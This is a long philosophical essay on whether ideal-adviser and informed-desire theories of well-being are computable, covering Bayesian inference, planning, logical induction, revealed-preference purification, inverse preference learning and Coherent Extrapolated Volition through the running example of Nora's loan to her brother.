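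Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, since otherwise it would be "useless to guide practical research". A nearly optimal adviser meets that standard, but an exactly optimal one may not. In their proofs, the agent AIXI also receives a number at each step that measures how well things are going. An ideal adviser has no such number, and the philosophical theory is supposed to supply the adviser's ranking of lives.

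### Calculating probabilities

A *Bayesian network* is a list of variables, each with a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. For example, whether Nora's brother finds work might influence whether he repays her, which might influence whether her husband finds out about the loan. Inference means calculating the probability of one variable given the observed values of others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too (Huggins 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*).

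A rough answer can be as hard to find as an exact one. In one example, a machine tosses a coin. On heads, it picks a random row of the truth table for a list of three-way judgments about 100 questions, and lights a lamp if the row satisfies them all. On tails, it tosses 105 more coins and lights the lamp only if they all land heads. The problem is to estimate the chance that the first coin landed heads, given that the lamp is lit. If the judgments are inconsistent, the chance is 0. If they are consistent, at least one of the 2^100 rows satisfies them all, so the chance is at least 32/33, or about 97%. An estimate within 0.4 of the truth would therefore reveal whether the judgments are consistent, so a fast way to make such estimates would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

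Intractability again depends on P ≠ NP, or on a slightly stronger assumption if the method can use random numbers. The example also relies on rules without exceptions and on an astronomically unlikely observation. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) points out that the hardness result covers networks with extreme probabilities, and gives a fast randomized method for networks without them. The method works if the other variables can change the probability of each value only by a moderate factor. If the brother's chance of repaying ranges from 20% to 60%, that factor is 3.

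The factors for the observed variables multiply. With 20 observations and a factor of 3 for each, the product is about 3.5 billion, and the guaranteed running time grows with it. So the method suits someone with a few pieces of evidence better than someone who is close to fully informed.

The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* notes that real networks often have structure that makes inference easier than in the worst case. For example, exact inference is fast when the network is close to a tree. One argument that efficient inference needs this kind of structure relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026.

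### Planning with incomplete information

Suppose that each month for five months, Nora lends her brother some money or waits, and then receives a good or bad report on him. A complete plan specifies her choice after every possible series of reports. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices, so there are 2^31, or about 2.1 billion, possible plans. If his situation were always one of ten, and she could see which one each month, she could work backwards from the last month, evaluating two actions in ten situations for each of five months. That is 100 evaluations.

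Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis prove that the gap is general in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). Planning takes polynomial time when the planner sees the state of the world, but it is PSPACE-complete when she sees only part of it and has a limited number of steps. Leike and Hutter cite a later proof that planning with partial observation and limited steps remains PSPACE-complete even if her actions only gather information, and a proof that it is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited.

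The undecidability result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption, but it matters little for a human life because lives are finite. Even with an endless future, a program can often find a nearly best plan by ignoring the distant part. If Nora gives each year 10% less weight than the year before, everything after the first 44 years has less than 1% of the total weight. The PSPACE result is more relevant. It would be a reason to expect intractability even if P = NP, because PSPACE might still be larger than P.

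Part of the difficulty comes from plans that are too long to write down. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that if the plan has to be short, the problem falls in a lower complexity class, which still contains NP. Advice for the actual Nora would have to be short anyway.

A fully informed adviser sees the state of the world, so she faces the easy version unless her job is to find the best policy for someone who sees only what Nora sees. In that case, she faces the hard version. Even the easy version is polynomial only in the number of possible states, and 50 yes-or-no facts allow about 10^15 of them.

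Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. If the usual assumptions about complexity hold, this is true of a machine that has to handle every case quickly, but the results are again worst-case results.

### Logical induction

Flawless reasoning also includes seeing every logical consequence of what one knows, and probability theory assumes this ability. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the basic facts of arithmetic, so someone whose credences obey the laws of probability must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposes a standard that a program can meet.

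"Logical Induction" models a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A slow, reliable process proves theorems day by day, while traders buy and sell at the current prices. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The market is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can exploit it.

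For example, suppose one claim costs 20 cents and another costs 30 cents, and a trader buys ten shares in each for a total of $5. The process then proves that at least one of the claims is true, without showing which. The shares are now worth at least $10. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat the purchase forever, so in a logical inductor the two prices must eventually add up to at least $1.

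Similar arguments yield many guarantees. Every price converges, because a trader could profit without limit from one that kept swinging between low and high. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability and every theorem costs $1. A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can prove them. If a fast program generates a series of theorems, the prices of later theorems are close to $1 by the time the program generates them, however long their proofs are. If no fast method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

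Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a market with two opposing programs. One combines more and more traders, each with a budget, into a single firm. The other examines the firm's strategy each day and finds prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the definition requires traders to respond to prices without sudden jumps. If the firm would buy a claim at one price and sell it at another, it would do neither at some price in between.

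These guarantees barely constrain the prices on any particular day. A market remains a logical inductor if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so the prices could be nonsense throughout Nora's lifetime. Also, no computable rule gives, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price must be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. With such a rule, a program could search for a proof of a sentence while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price was still outside the margin after the given day. It would always find either a proof or such a price, because the price of an unprovable sentence eventually stays at least some fixed distance below $1. The program could therefore decide, for any sentence, whether it is provable, which is impossible.

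Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It would also do only part of an ideal adviser's job. It could assign a probability to "Nora's most coherent set of verdicts has her lending the money" once someone had defined coherence, but it doesn't choose which questions to think about or decide what to do. If a claim can be neither proved nor refuted, its probability settles strictly between 0 and 1, so the adviser would never become certain either way.

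### Experiencing every possible life

Even perfect reasoning might not let one mind compare all the lives open to a person. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls objections that he, David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb published between 1988 and 1995. They doubted that anyone could have what Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of every option. Sobel's example is a first kiss. An adviser who has experienced one possible first kiss can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody. Ten possible first kisses can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, but only one kiss comes first in each order.

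Rosati added that the traits a person needs to appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another. An adviser who could appreciate both might be too unlike Nora to speak for her. Velleman objected that the same facts can take the form of numbers, pictures or stories, each of which might produce different desires, so "vividly informed" does not identify a single state of mind.

If the adviser's ranking depends on the order in which she experiences the lives, full information does not determine a single ranking for Nora until someone chooses an order, and more computing power would not change that. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end, but she would then only remember being inexperienced, which differs from actually being so.

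Many copies of Nora could instead live one life each and rate it from 0 to 100. Each copy could have a genuine first kiss, and a program that could simulate a person could run them all. But no copy would have compared two lives, and an 80 from a copy who became easily contented might mean less than a 60 from one who became demanding. There would also be too many copies, since forty yes-or-no choices allow about a trillion lives. Reading their ratings at one per second would take about 35,000 years.

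### Requiring less information

Some versions of the theory require much less than full information. Bernard Williams required only that a person have no relevant false beliefs. In his example, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix petrol with tonic, believing that the petrol is gin. Correcting that one belief is enough to show that he has no reason to drink the mixture. David Lewis required a person to imagine the options accurately, but not to know every fact. Sobel suggests the reason is that a person can have a completely accurate sense of what an option would be like without knowing all truths.

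This makes the adviser's task far smaller. To compare two careers, she needs two forecasts instead of a trillion. Correcting a false belief may require her to revise others, so the results on belief revision still apply, but the revision might involve only a few sentences.

It is hard for Nora to know when she has learned enough. Learning that the hospital job pays more might lead her to prefer it, learning about the night shifts might reverse that preference, and learning that the night shifts end after a year might reverse it again. Unless she knows some limit on how much the remaining facts could matter, she can't tell whether her current preference is final, just as the adviser who keeps answering "no" about a program that hasn't halted yet can't tell whether that answer will change.

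### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) asks why a theory that bases a person's good on her desires should prefer improved desires to actual ones. Sobel quotes Enoch's comparison with a watch. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery before checking the time, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the reading determined the time, every reading would be right and charging the battery would be pointless. Similarly, improving Nora's information makes sense if her desires indicate some independent fact about her good. But these theories hold that her desires determine what is good for her.

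Informed desires give more plausible verdicts, but Enoch replies that many different theories could give the same verdicts, so a theory needs further support. He is also not persuaded by the fact that people normally look for information before deciding what is good for them, since they may do so because they believe, rightly or wrongly, in independent facts about value. Enoch accepts that his argument leaves room for a *revisionary* theory, which treats ordinary thinking about value as partly confused and offers a replacement. Sobel points out that many supporters of idealization, including Brandt and Railton, intended their theories to be revisionary.

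Sobel's main answer is that information makes a desire more truly a desire *for* its object. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would have. The fact she is missing is about what the marriage would be like, not about its value. Similarly, someone who cleanses her palate between flavours of ice cream is trying to taste each one accurately, and she doesn't need to assume that there is already a right answer about which is her favourite.

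Sobel also notes that someone rigging a theory to produce familiar verdicts would be unlikely to choose an adviser whose wishes are so hard to know. The hardness results support this a little, but a philosopher who guesses what the adviser would want can still make a convenient guess. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how different the roles of idealization can be.

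Sobel's answer seems to me the better of the two, but it has a price.

The support for idealizing comes from the perfect forecast, and he accepts that an idealization loses that support if it cannot guarantee such a forecast. An adviser with less information is easier to compute, but she has less authority if the missing facts would change how the options seem to her.

The watch comparison also matters for testing approximations. If desires only indicate what is good for Nora, someone could check an easily computed approximation of her adviser against other evidence about her good. But if the adviser's wishes determine what is good for her, an approximation can be tested only against the adviser's exact verdict, which may be impossible to compute.

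Donald Hubin relies on a person's intrinsic desires, meaning what she actually wants for its own sake, rather than on hypothetical desires. On his view, information only helps her find the means to satisfy them. If getting something disappoints her, that is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. Enoch replies that giving priority to intrinsic desires also needs a justification. They are also hard to identify in practice, because someone would have to infer them from what she says and chooses, and both may be inconsistent.

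## Recovering one person's preferences from inconsistent choices

We have to find out what Nora's intrinsic desires are before we can apply any theory that builds on them, or any theory about what she would want after learning more. Paul Samuelson proposed economists' standard way to infer preferences from behaviour in 1938. If a person picks one option when she could have had another, she *reveals* a preference for the option she picked. But people's choices often reveal conflicting preferences.

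Suppose Nora can help her brother in three ways: lend him money (A), help him with job applications (B), or let him stay in her spare room (C). On six occasions she has to choose between two of these. She picks A over B three times, B over C twice, and C over A once. These choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the three options fits them all.

Many economists treat such conflicts as mistakes and try to reconstruct a person's *purified* preferences, the ones she would have acted on if she had made no errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, trace an influential version of this approach to Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler. Sunstein and Thaler count a decision as a mistake if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Purification is therefore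 a form of idealization that starts from behaviour.

The simplest way to purify Nora's choices is to drop as few of them as possible. The table shows how many of the six choices each ranking keeps, first for her actual choices and then for when she makes each of the three choices twice.

| Ranking, best first | Kept with counts 3, 2, 1 | Kept with counts 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 4 |
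| C, A, B | 4 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 2 |

If we drop the single choice of C over A from Nora's actual choices, only the ranking A, B, C fits the rest. Dropping it is reasonable if errors are rare and random. If each choice has a 20% chance of being an error, and all six rankings were equally likely to begin with, then A, B, C has a probability of about 72%. But if Nora chose C over A after a good sleep and made the other five choices late at night, the choice of C over A may be the only one that reflects what she wants, and we can't detect that by counting choices.

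With equal counts, three rankings tie. Following the majority of the tied rankings on each pair recreates the original cycle, because two put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. (Several voters can produce a cycle in the same way.) A faster computer wouldn't break the tie, since comparing six rankings already takes almost no computation.

### Finding the largest consistent subset

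A program can easily test whether choices are consistent. It draws an arrow from each chosen option to the rejected one and checks whether following the arrows ever leads back to the starting option.

Shopping data work similarly, except that each purchase reveals a preference over every other basket the person could have afforded. Suppose apples cost $2 each and loaves $1 in the first week, and Nora buys four apples and two loaves for $10. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and four loaves, again for $10. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $8, so she reveals a strict preference for each basket over the other.

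This violates the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, which rules out any cycle of revealed preferences where, at some step, the person turned down a basket cheaper than the one she bought. Purchases satisfy the axiom if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains them all.

In *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues compare three measures of how close a set of purchases comes to satisfying such axioms. *Afriat's index* is 0.8 for Nora, because the conflict disappears if each purchase counts as evidence only that she prefers it to baskets that cost less than 80% of what she spent. A program can compute this index in polynomial time. *Varian's index* allows a different percentage for each purchase, which makes it NP-hard to compute. The *Houtman-Maks index* is the size of the largest consistent subset of purchases. It is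 also NP-hard to compute, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee finding a consistent subset that is at least some fixed fraction, such as 1%, of the largest size.

The proof turns the problem of finding the largest group of wedding guests with no feuds among them into a problem about Nora's purchases. Each guest gets a shopping trip on which Nora buys that guest's own good for $1, while the goods of the guest's enemies cost almost nothing and everyone else's cost $2. If two guests are feuding, Nora could have bought the other's good more cheaply on each trip, so the two purchases conflict. If they aren't, the other's good cost more on each trip, so the purchases don't conflict. The largest consistent set of purchases is therefore the same size as the largest group with no feuds.

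In the hardest cases, a large share of the choices must be dropped, but someone who is mostly consistent is easier to handle. When choices conflict only in pairs, finding the fewest to drop is the Vertex Cover problem again. If dropping ten of 1,000 choices would be enough, a program can keep almost as many as possible by repeatedly finding a conflicting pair and dropping both choices. At least one choice in each pair had to be dropped anyway, so the program drops at most 20 and keeps at least 980.

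Pairwise choices like Nora's are also easy to handle if there are few options, however many choices she makes. With twenty options, a program can find the best ranking for each of the roughly one million subsets, building up from the smaller ones, instead of checking all of the approximately 2.4 × 10^18 possible rankings. In practice, optimization software computes the Houtman-Maks index for typical laboratory data in seconds.

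A different weakness of the index is that tiny changes in the data can alter it a lot. Suppose apples and loaves had both cost $1.50 in the first week, so that both baskets cost $9. Nora's purchases would still conflict, and the largest consistent subset would contain only one of them. If loaves had cost a cent more, she couldn't have afforded the second basket that week, and both purchases would be consistent. Afriat's index is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't register the conflict in the first. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) shows that the Houtman-Maks index is accurate but discontinuous, while Afriat's and Varian's are continuous but inaccurate. No index can be both accurate and continuous, because some inconsistent data sets are arbitrarily close to consistent ones.

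### Several rankings and conditional preferences

*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) introduced the approach of explaining choices with more than one ranking instead of dropping some of them. Two rankings explain Nora's cycle. The ranking A, B, C explains why she picks A over B and B over C, and C, A, B explains why she picks C over A. Perhaps she uses one when she is worried about money and the other when she isn't. Since a separate ranking for every choice would explain any set of choices, the aim is to use as few rankings as possible.

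Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, prove that finding the smallest number of rankings that explains a person's choices is NP-hard when the choices come from an arbitrary collection of menus. In effect, their proof translates the problem of seating wedding guests at as few tables as possible while keeping enemies apart. Each guest gets a menu containing that guest and all their enemies, and the chooser picks the guest. Two enemies appear on each other's menus, so no single ranking can explain both choices. But one ranking can explain the choices for everyone at the same table by placing those guests above all the others. The smallest number of rankings therefore equals the smallest number of tables.

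*The computational complexity of rationalizing boundedly rational choice behavior* (Demuynck 2011) proves that deciding whether two rankings are enough is already NP-complete. The seating translation doesn't show this, because seating guests at two tables is an easy problem.

The problem is easier if the choices are consistent and cover every possible menu. A program can then take the person's favourite from the full set, remove it, and repeat until it has the whole ranking. Apesteguia and Ballester also show that, given a single choice from every menu, consistent or not, a program can find the fewest rankings that explain the choices in only slightly more than polynomial time. This result is of limited help because it needs a choice from every menu, and 30 options form over a billion menus.

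A cycle may involve no error. Suppose Nora first rules out lending money (A) whenever offering the spare room (C) would do, and then picks from what remains by the ranking A, B, C. She will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Dropping the choice of C over A as a mistake would remove a rule she follows deliberately.

People's preferences can also depend on circumstances. A *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, lists the questions a person faces and gives her preferred answer to each, depending on her answers to certain others. Suppose Nora prefers lending to not lending. If she lends, she would rather tell her husband, and if she doesn't, she would rather say nothing than worry him. An *improving flip* changes one answer to the one she prefers, given the rest. Outcome X *dominates* outcome Y if a series of improving flips leads from Y to X. For example, lending and telling her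 husband dominates not lending and saying nothing, because she can get from the second outcome to the first by switching to lending and then to telling him, and each switch is an improving flip.

Here we can easily find the best outcome by settling the question of lending first. The same method works whenever the questions don't depend on each other in a circle. Comparing two outcomes can be much harder, because the series of flips between them may be very long. In 2004 Craig Boutilier and colleagues gave a polynomial-time method for making these comparisons when the questions are yes-or-no, each depends on at most one other, and there are no circles.

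Preferences can be circular even when each one sounds sensible. Suppose Nora would rather visit her brother if she hasn't phoned him, but not if she has. She would also rather phone if she is going to visit, but not if she isn't. If she starts out planning to do neither, she will prefer to visit, then to phone first, then to cancel the visit, and then not to phone, which brings her back to the start. In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) prove that for CP-nets in general, both detecting such cycles and comparing two outcomes are PSPACE-complete. They do this by translating planning problems, in which a program has to find actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal, into questions about CP-nets.

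### When behaviour doesn't contain the answer

Each of these problems has an answer that a program could find with enough computing power, though it may need a lot. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a difficulty that would remain even if the program had unlimited computing power and knew exactly what Nora would do in every situation.

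They divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. A *reward function* represents what she wants, by giving a number to each action in each situation. A *planner* turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all her biases. Observation reveals only the behaviour that the two produce together, and any reward function fits any behaviour if it has a suitable planner. A sensible account might be that Nora wants her brother back on his feet but puts off awkward conversations. Three absurd accounts predict exactly the same behaviour:

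- She wants to do precisely what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants nothing, and would act the same way whatever she wanted.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks the action she wants least.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Suppose the sensible account takes a million bits. Running that program produces Nora's behaviour, so her behaviour can also be described in about a million bits. The absurd account only adds a short statement that what she does is what she wants, so it is never much longer than the sensible one.

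An account of a person's choices may be much shorter if it doesn't need to say which of them are mistakes, because that information can be very detailed. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture and support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational.

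They also show that reversing the signs of both the sensible reward function and its planner gives an account of similar length, in which Nora wants the opposite of what she seems to want. This resembles the reversed division in a coherence network, except that here the reversal adds some length. If it took 20 extra bits, Solomonoff's method would give the reversed account about a millionth of the original's weight. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and it is hard to see why that choice should determine what Nora wants.

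According to Armstrong and Mindermann, recovering preferences also requires *normative assumptions* about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A common one is *noisy rationality*, which says that people choose better options more often, with the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its value. On one standard scale, a person picks an option worth 1 more than its only rival about 73% of the time. This assumption rules out the absurd accounts, but it fails when errors are systematic. For example, someone who puts off every dental appointment would seem not to care about her teeth.

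People often agree when they judge one another's desires and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob is playing confidently, and she calls. She may want to win, and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her reasoning would distinguish these cases, but reading it from her brain would require further assumptions about what the brain's parts represent.

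In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tested a method that initially assumes noisy rationality, then learns a person's biases from her behaviour. In 2023 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate analysed how far behaviour can depart from several standard assumptions before a program that relies on them infers the wrong preferences. Both approaches still need some initial assumption.

### Whether there is anything to recover

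Under Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, Nora may have true preferences that her behaviour doesn't reveal. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubt that people always have such preferences. They cite a 1990 experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and could sell it back. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Already having the mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but that doesn't show which price is mistaken.

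In their view, purification treats a person as an *inner rational agent* inside a psychological shell. The agent's reasoning is supposed to produce a complete ranking that doesn't depend on how the options are presented, while the shell distorts the result. They point out that psychologists can explain how presentation affects choices by studying attention, without assuming such an agent.

They also ask whether perfect reasoning would make a person's choices consistent. Joe chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, but with unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. He knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts and his values don't determine which is better, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, and his choice depends on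 the display as much as Joe's does.

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions this critique and argues that purification doesn't need an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, that is evidence that he prefers fruit to cake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *‘On the Econ within’* that Joe may regret the cake in front of a mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking him which situation reflects his true self doesn't settle this, because his answer may also depend on where he is.

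This reply is convincing for cake and fruit, but some choices can still be mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that energy customers who pay more for an identical product are probably making one. Their argument undermines the assumption that every pair of options has a correct ranking.

One can also purify choices without that assumption. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues consider a doctor whose unconscious patient once gave inconsistent answers to a survey. They suggest that the doctor estimate how the patient distorts probabilities, then work out what she would choose without the distortion. Infante and colleagues object that the patient knew the probabilities, so she had no false belief to correct. They would accept the calculation as *regularization*, a way of fitting untidy data to a model the doctor needs, with no claim that the patient really has those preferences. Dropping the fewest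 of Nora's choices also makes sense as regularization. It gives her a usable ranking, but one with less authority if it isn't what she really wants.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* treats the dispute as a choice between two axioms. Under *normative context-independence*, what is good for a person doesn't depend on how her options are presented. Under *consumer sovereignty*, her own choices have authority. If those choices change with the presentation, a theory can't fully satisfy both axioms.

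Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's method instead leaves some options unranked. It sets aside choices that a person made when she couldn't properly attend to the options or process the information, and ranks two options only if her remaining choices between them don't depend on how they are presented. Infante and colleagues call the basic rule, with no choices set aside, "rather unhelpful" because it leaves so much open. But if nothing about Joe determines whether cake or fruit is better for him, leaving them unranked is not an omission. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms of the field and identifies limitations in Sugden's alternative, which values people's opportunities to choose.

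## Extrapolated volition

If Nora's choices don't determine which kind of help she would rather give her brother, perhaps the choice she would make after more thought does. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed using a version of this idea to set the goal of an extremely capable AI. The AI would work out what people would want under better conditions and act where those wishes agree. Most of the computational questions already arise for a single person.

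In the simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take A, but his *volition*, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is to have B. A procedure called the *dynamic* gets from one to the other. It starts with a model of the person's mind and asks what he would want under four conditions:

- He knew more. Fred learns where the diamond is.
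- He thought faster. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler method if he had another week to think.
- He was more the person he wished he were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. His volition doesn't include killing Steve.
- He had grown up farther together with other people. The model includes conversation and friendship, because nobody develops alone in a padded cell.

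A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reduces these to three directions: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge and self-control.

Three quantities describe how far to trust the result. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. He would readily agree with a short-distance volition, need a long education before agreeing with a medium-distance one, and find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

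Distance, spread and muddle should all make the AI more cautious, especially about causing things rather than preventing them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down, rather than guess.

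### What the proposal leaves open

Yudkowsky calls the three quantities ad hoc and gives no way to calculate them. Muddle is the easiest to define precisely. An outcome is free of muddle if a person who got it would still want it, so it is a fixed point of her wishes. With n connected yes-or-no questions, there are 2^n possible outcomes. Deciding whether any of them is a fixed point is NP-complete, even if a program can quickly predict what she would want after each one. To see why, suppose Nora has a list of judgments, each requiring at least one of three given answers. She would be content with any outcome that satisfies the whole list, and would otherwise wish that the answer to the first question were different. Her wishes have a fixed point exactly when the judgments can all be satisfied together, so deciding whether one exists would solve 3-SAT.

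Spread depends on the computer as well as the person, since it includes wishes that are unpredictable only because the calculation is intractable. A faster computer could find less spread in Nora and act on wishes that a slower one would leave alone. Intractability doesn't leave the AI without instructions, because it has been told not to act when it can't predict her. But it would then hold back because of the computer's limits, and Nora might have wanted it to act.

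The order of the steps is also unclear. The dynamic should count only the desires a person would want it to count, but identifying them already requires some extrapolation. Yudkowsky suggests working in rounds. The dynamic first works out what Nora would mean by wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then makes her wiser in that sense and repeats the process. He says the order of evaluation "can iterate into a steady state", but doesn't show that it will. He also doesn't say how many rounds there should be or how long each should last. His examples range from an extra week of thought to fifty years of growing up.

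### From defining value to estimating it

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton 2010) presents the proposal as an alternative to programming a particular ethical theory into a machine. The machine would instead discover what goals we would want it to have after reflection. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson 2013) explains that the proposal resembles an ideal-adviser theory but has a different purpose. An ideal-adviser theory defines what is good for a person, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV, the paper's name for the extrapolation of one person, only has to help an AI find out what is good for her with reasonable accuracy.

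They also distinguish idealizing a person from extrapolating her. A philosopher can stipulate that an idealized Nora is logically perfect, but an extrapolated Nora has to develop from the actual one through some process, which might never finish.

Muehlhauser and Williamson consider whether Sobel's objections to ideal advisers also apply to extrapolated volition. One objection is that Nora's extrapolated views at 40 might conflict with those at 60. Adapting an idea of Nick Bostrom's, they suggest a parliament in which simulated versions of Nora from different ages and paths of development vote and trade with one another. Nobody then has to live one life after another, forgetting each before starting the next. But no member has lived all the lives, and if most paths drive people mad, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be mad.

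Another objection is that an extrapolated Nora might get so used to a better existence that she thinks the actual Nora would be better off dead. The parliament doesn't clearly help here. A comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, evidently by Yudkowsky, traces the problem to people's habit of judging gains and losses relative to their current position. That habit already leads to circular choices, so any extrapolation that produces consistent preferences would have to remove it anyway.

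### Whether reflection settles

Suppose Nora reflects on the loan once a day, and a fixed rule determines each day's views from the previous day's. If she thought yesterday that she ought to lend, she thinks today that she ought to keep her brother's secret. If she thought yesterday that she ought to keep the secret, she thinks today that she ought to tell her husband, because half the savings are his. She thinks today that she ought to lend unless she thought yesterday that she ought to tell her husband, since telling him would break her brother's condition.

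| Day | Lend? | Keep the secret? | Tell her husband? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | yes |
| 6 | no | no | no |

On day 7 she is back where she started. Each step makes some sense, but she never settles. If the dynamic stops on day 365, the result is that she ought not to lend the money, but if it stops two days later, she ought to. Averaging over the cycle doesn't help, because she favours lending on exactly half the days.

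The repetition is easy to notice here because Nora has only eight possible states. If a person's memory can grow without limit, no program can tell in every case whether she will settle. For instance, she could alternate between two views until a given program halts, and then stick with one. Predicting in every such case whether she settles would solve the halting problem.

Whether a person's view will ever settle isn't even limit computable, meaning that no program's guesses always converge on the right answer. If one did, someone could run it on a description of herself, changing her mind whenever its current guess is that she will settle and keeping her view whenever its guess is that she won't. If the guesses converge on "she will settle", she changes her mind forever, and if they converge on "she won't", she settles, so the program is wrong in both cases. Finding her final view, if she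 has one, is easier. A program that keeps reporting her current view will eventually report the final one, though there may be no way to tell when it has.

Like the person who held 100 yes-or-no views, a person with s bits of memory who reflects by a fixed rule with no outside influence must stop or repeat a state within 2^s steps, so the question is decidable and in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-complete, because a fixed rule of revision can simulate any calculation that fits in the same memory.

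The limit of 2^s steps is far too large to be useful. For a mind with a million bits, far smaller than a human's, the limit has 301,030 digits. But a program can easily recognize someone who settles early by running two copies of her, one twice as fast as the other, and comparing them after each step of the slower one. If she settles or starts to loop, the copies will match by the time the slower one first repeats a state. In Nora's case, that takes six days.

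If Nora receives new information, returning to an earlier state no longer guarantees that she will go through the same changes again. She might hold the same views in March as in January but hear different news the next day. If the news comes from a source that follows a fixed rule and has r bits of memory, a program can treat Nora and the source as a single closed system, which must repeat within 2^(s+r) steps. If nobody knows what the news will be, the program can check whether some series of reports would keep her changing her mind forever. This problem is still in PSPACE if there are finitely many possible reports.

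The problem gets harder if someone is trying to guide Nora. Suppose a friend chooses which argument she hears each day but can't control the news. Deciding whether the friend can guarantee that she settles is *EXPTIME-complete*, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably can't be solved in polynomial time, so no algorithm can solve every case of this one in polynomial time, even if P = NP.

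### More than one place to settle

Even if every process of reflection reached a stable end point, different processes might reach different ones. Joe Carlsmith raised this worry in a 2021 essay on the limits of idealized values. Suppose Nora hears one argument that loans damage relationships between siblings and another that family should always come first. She accepts an argument only if it doesn't conflict with one she has already accepted. She won't lend if she hears them in that order, but she will if she hears them in the reverse order. Both end points are stable, and each version of Nora thinks the other was misled.

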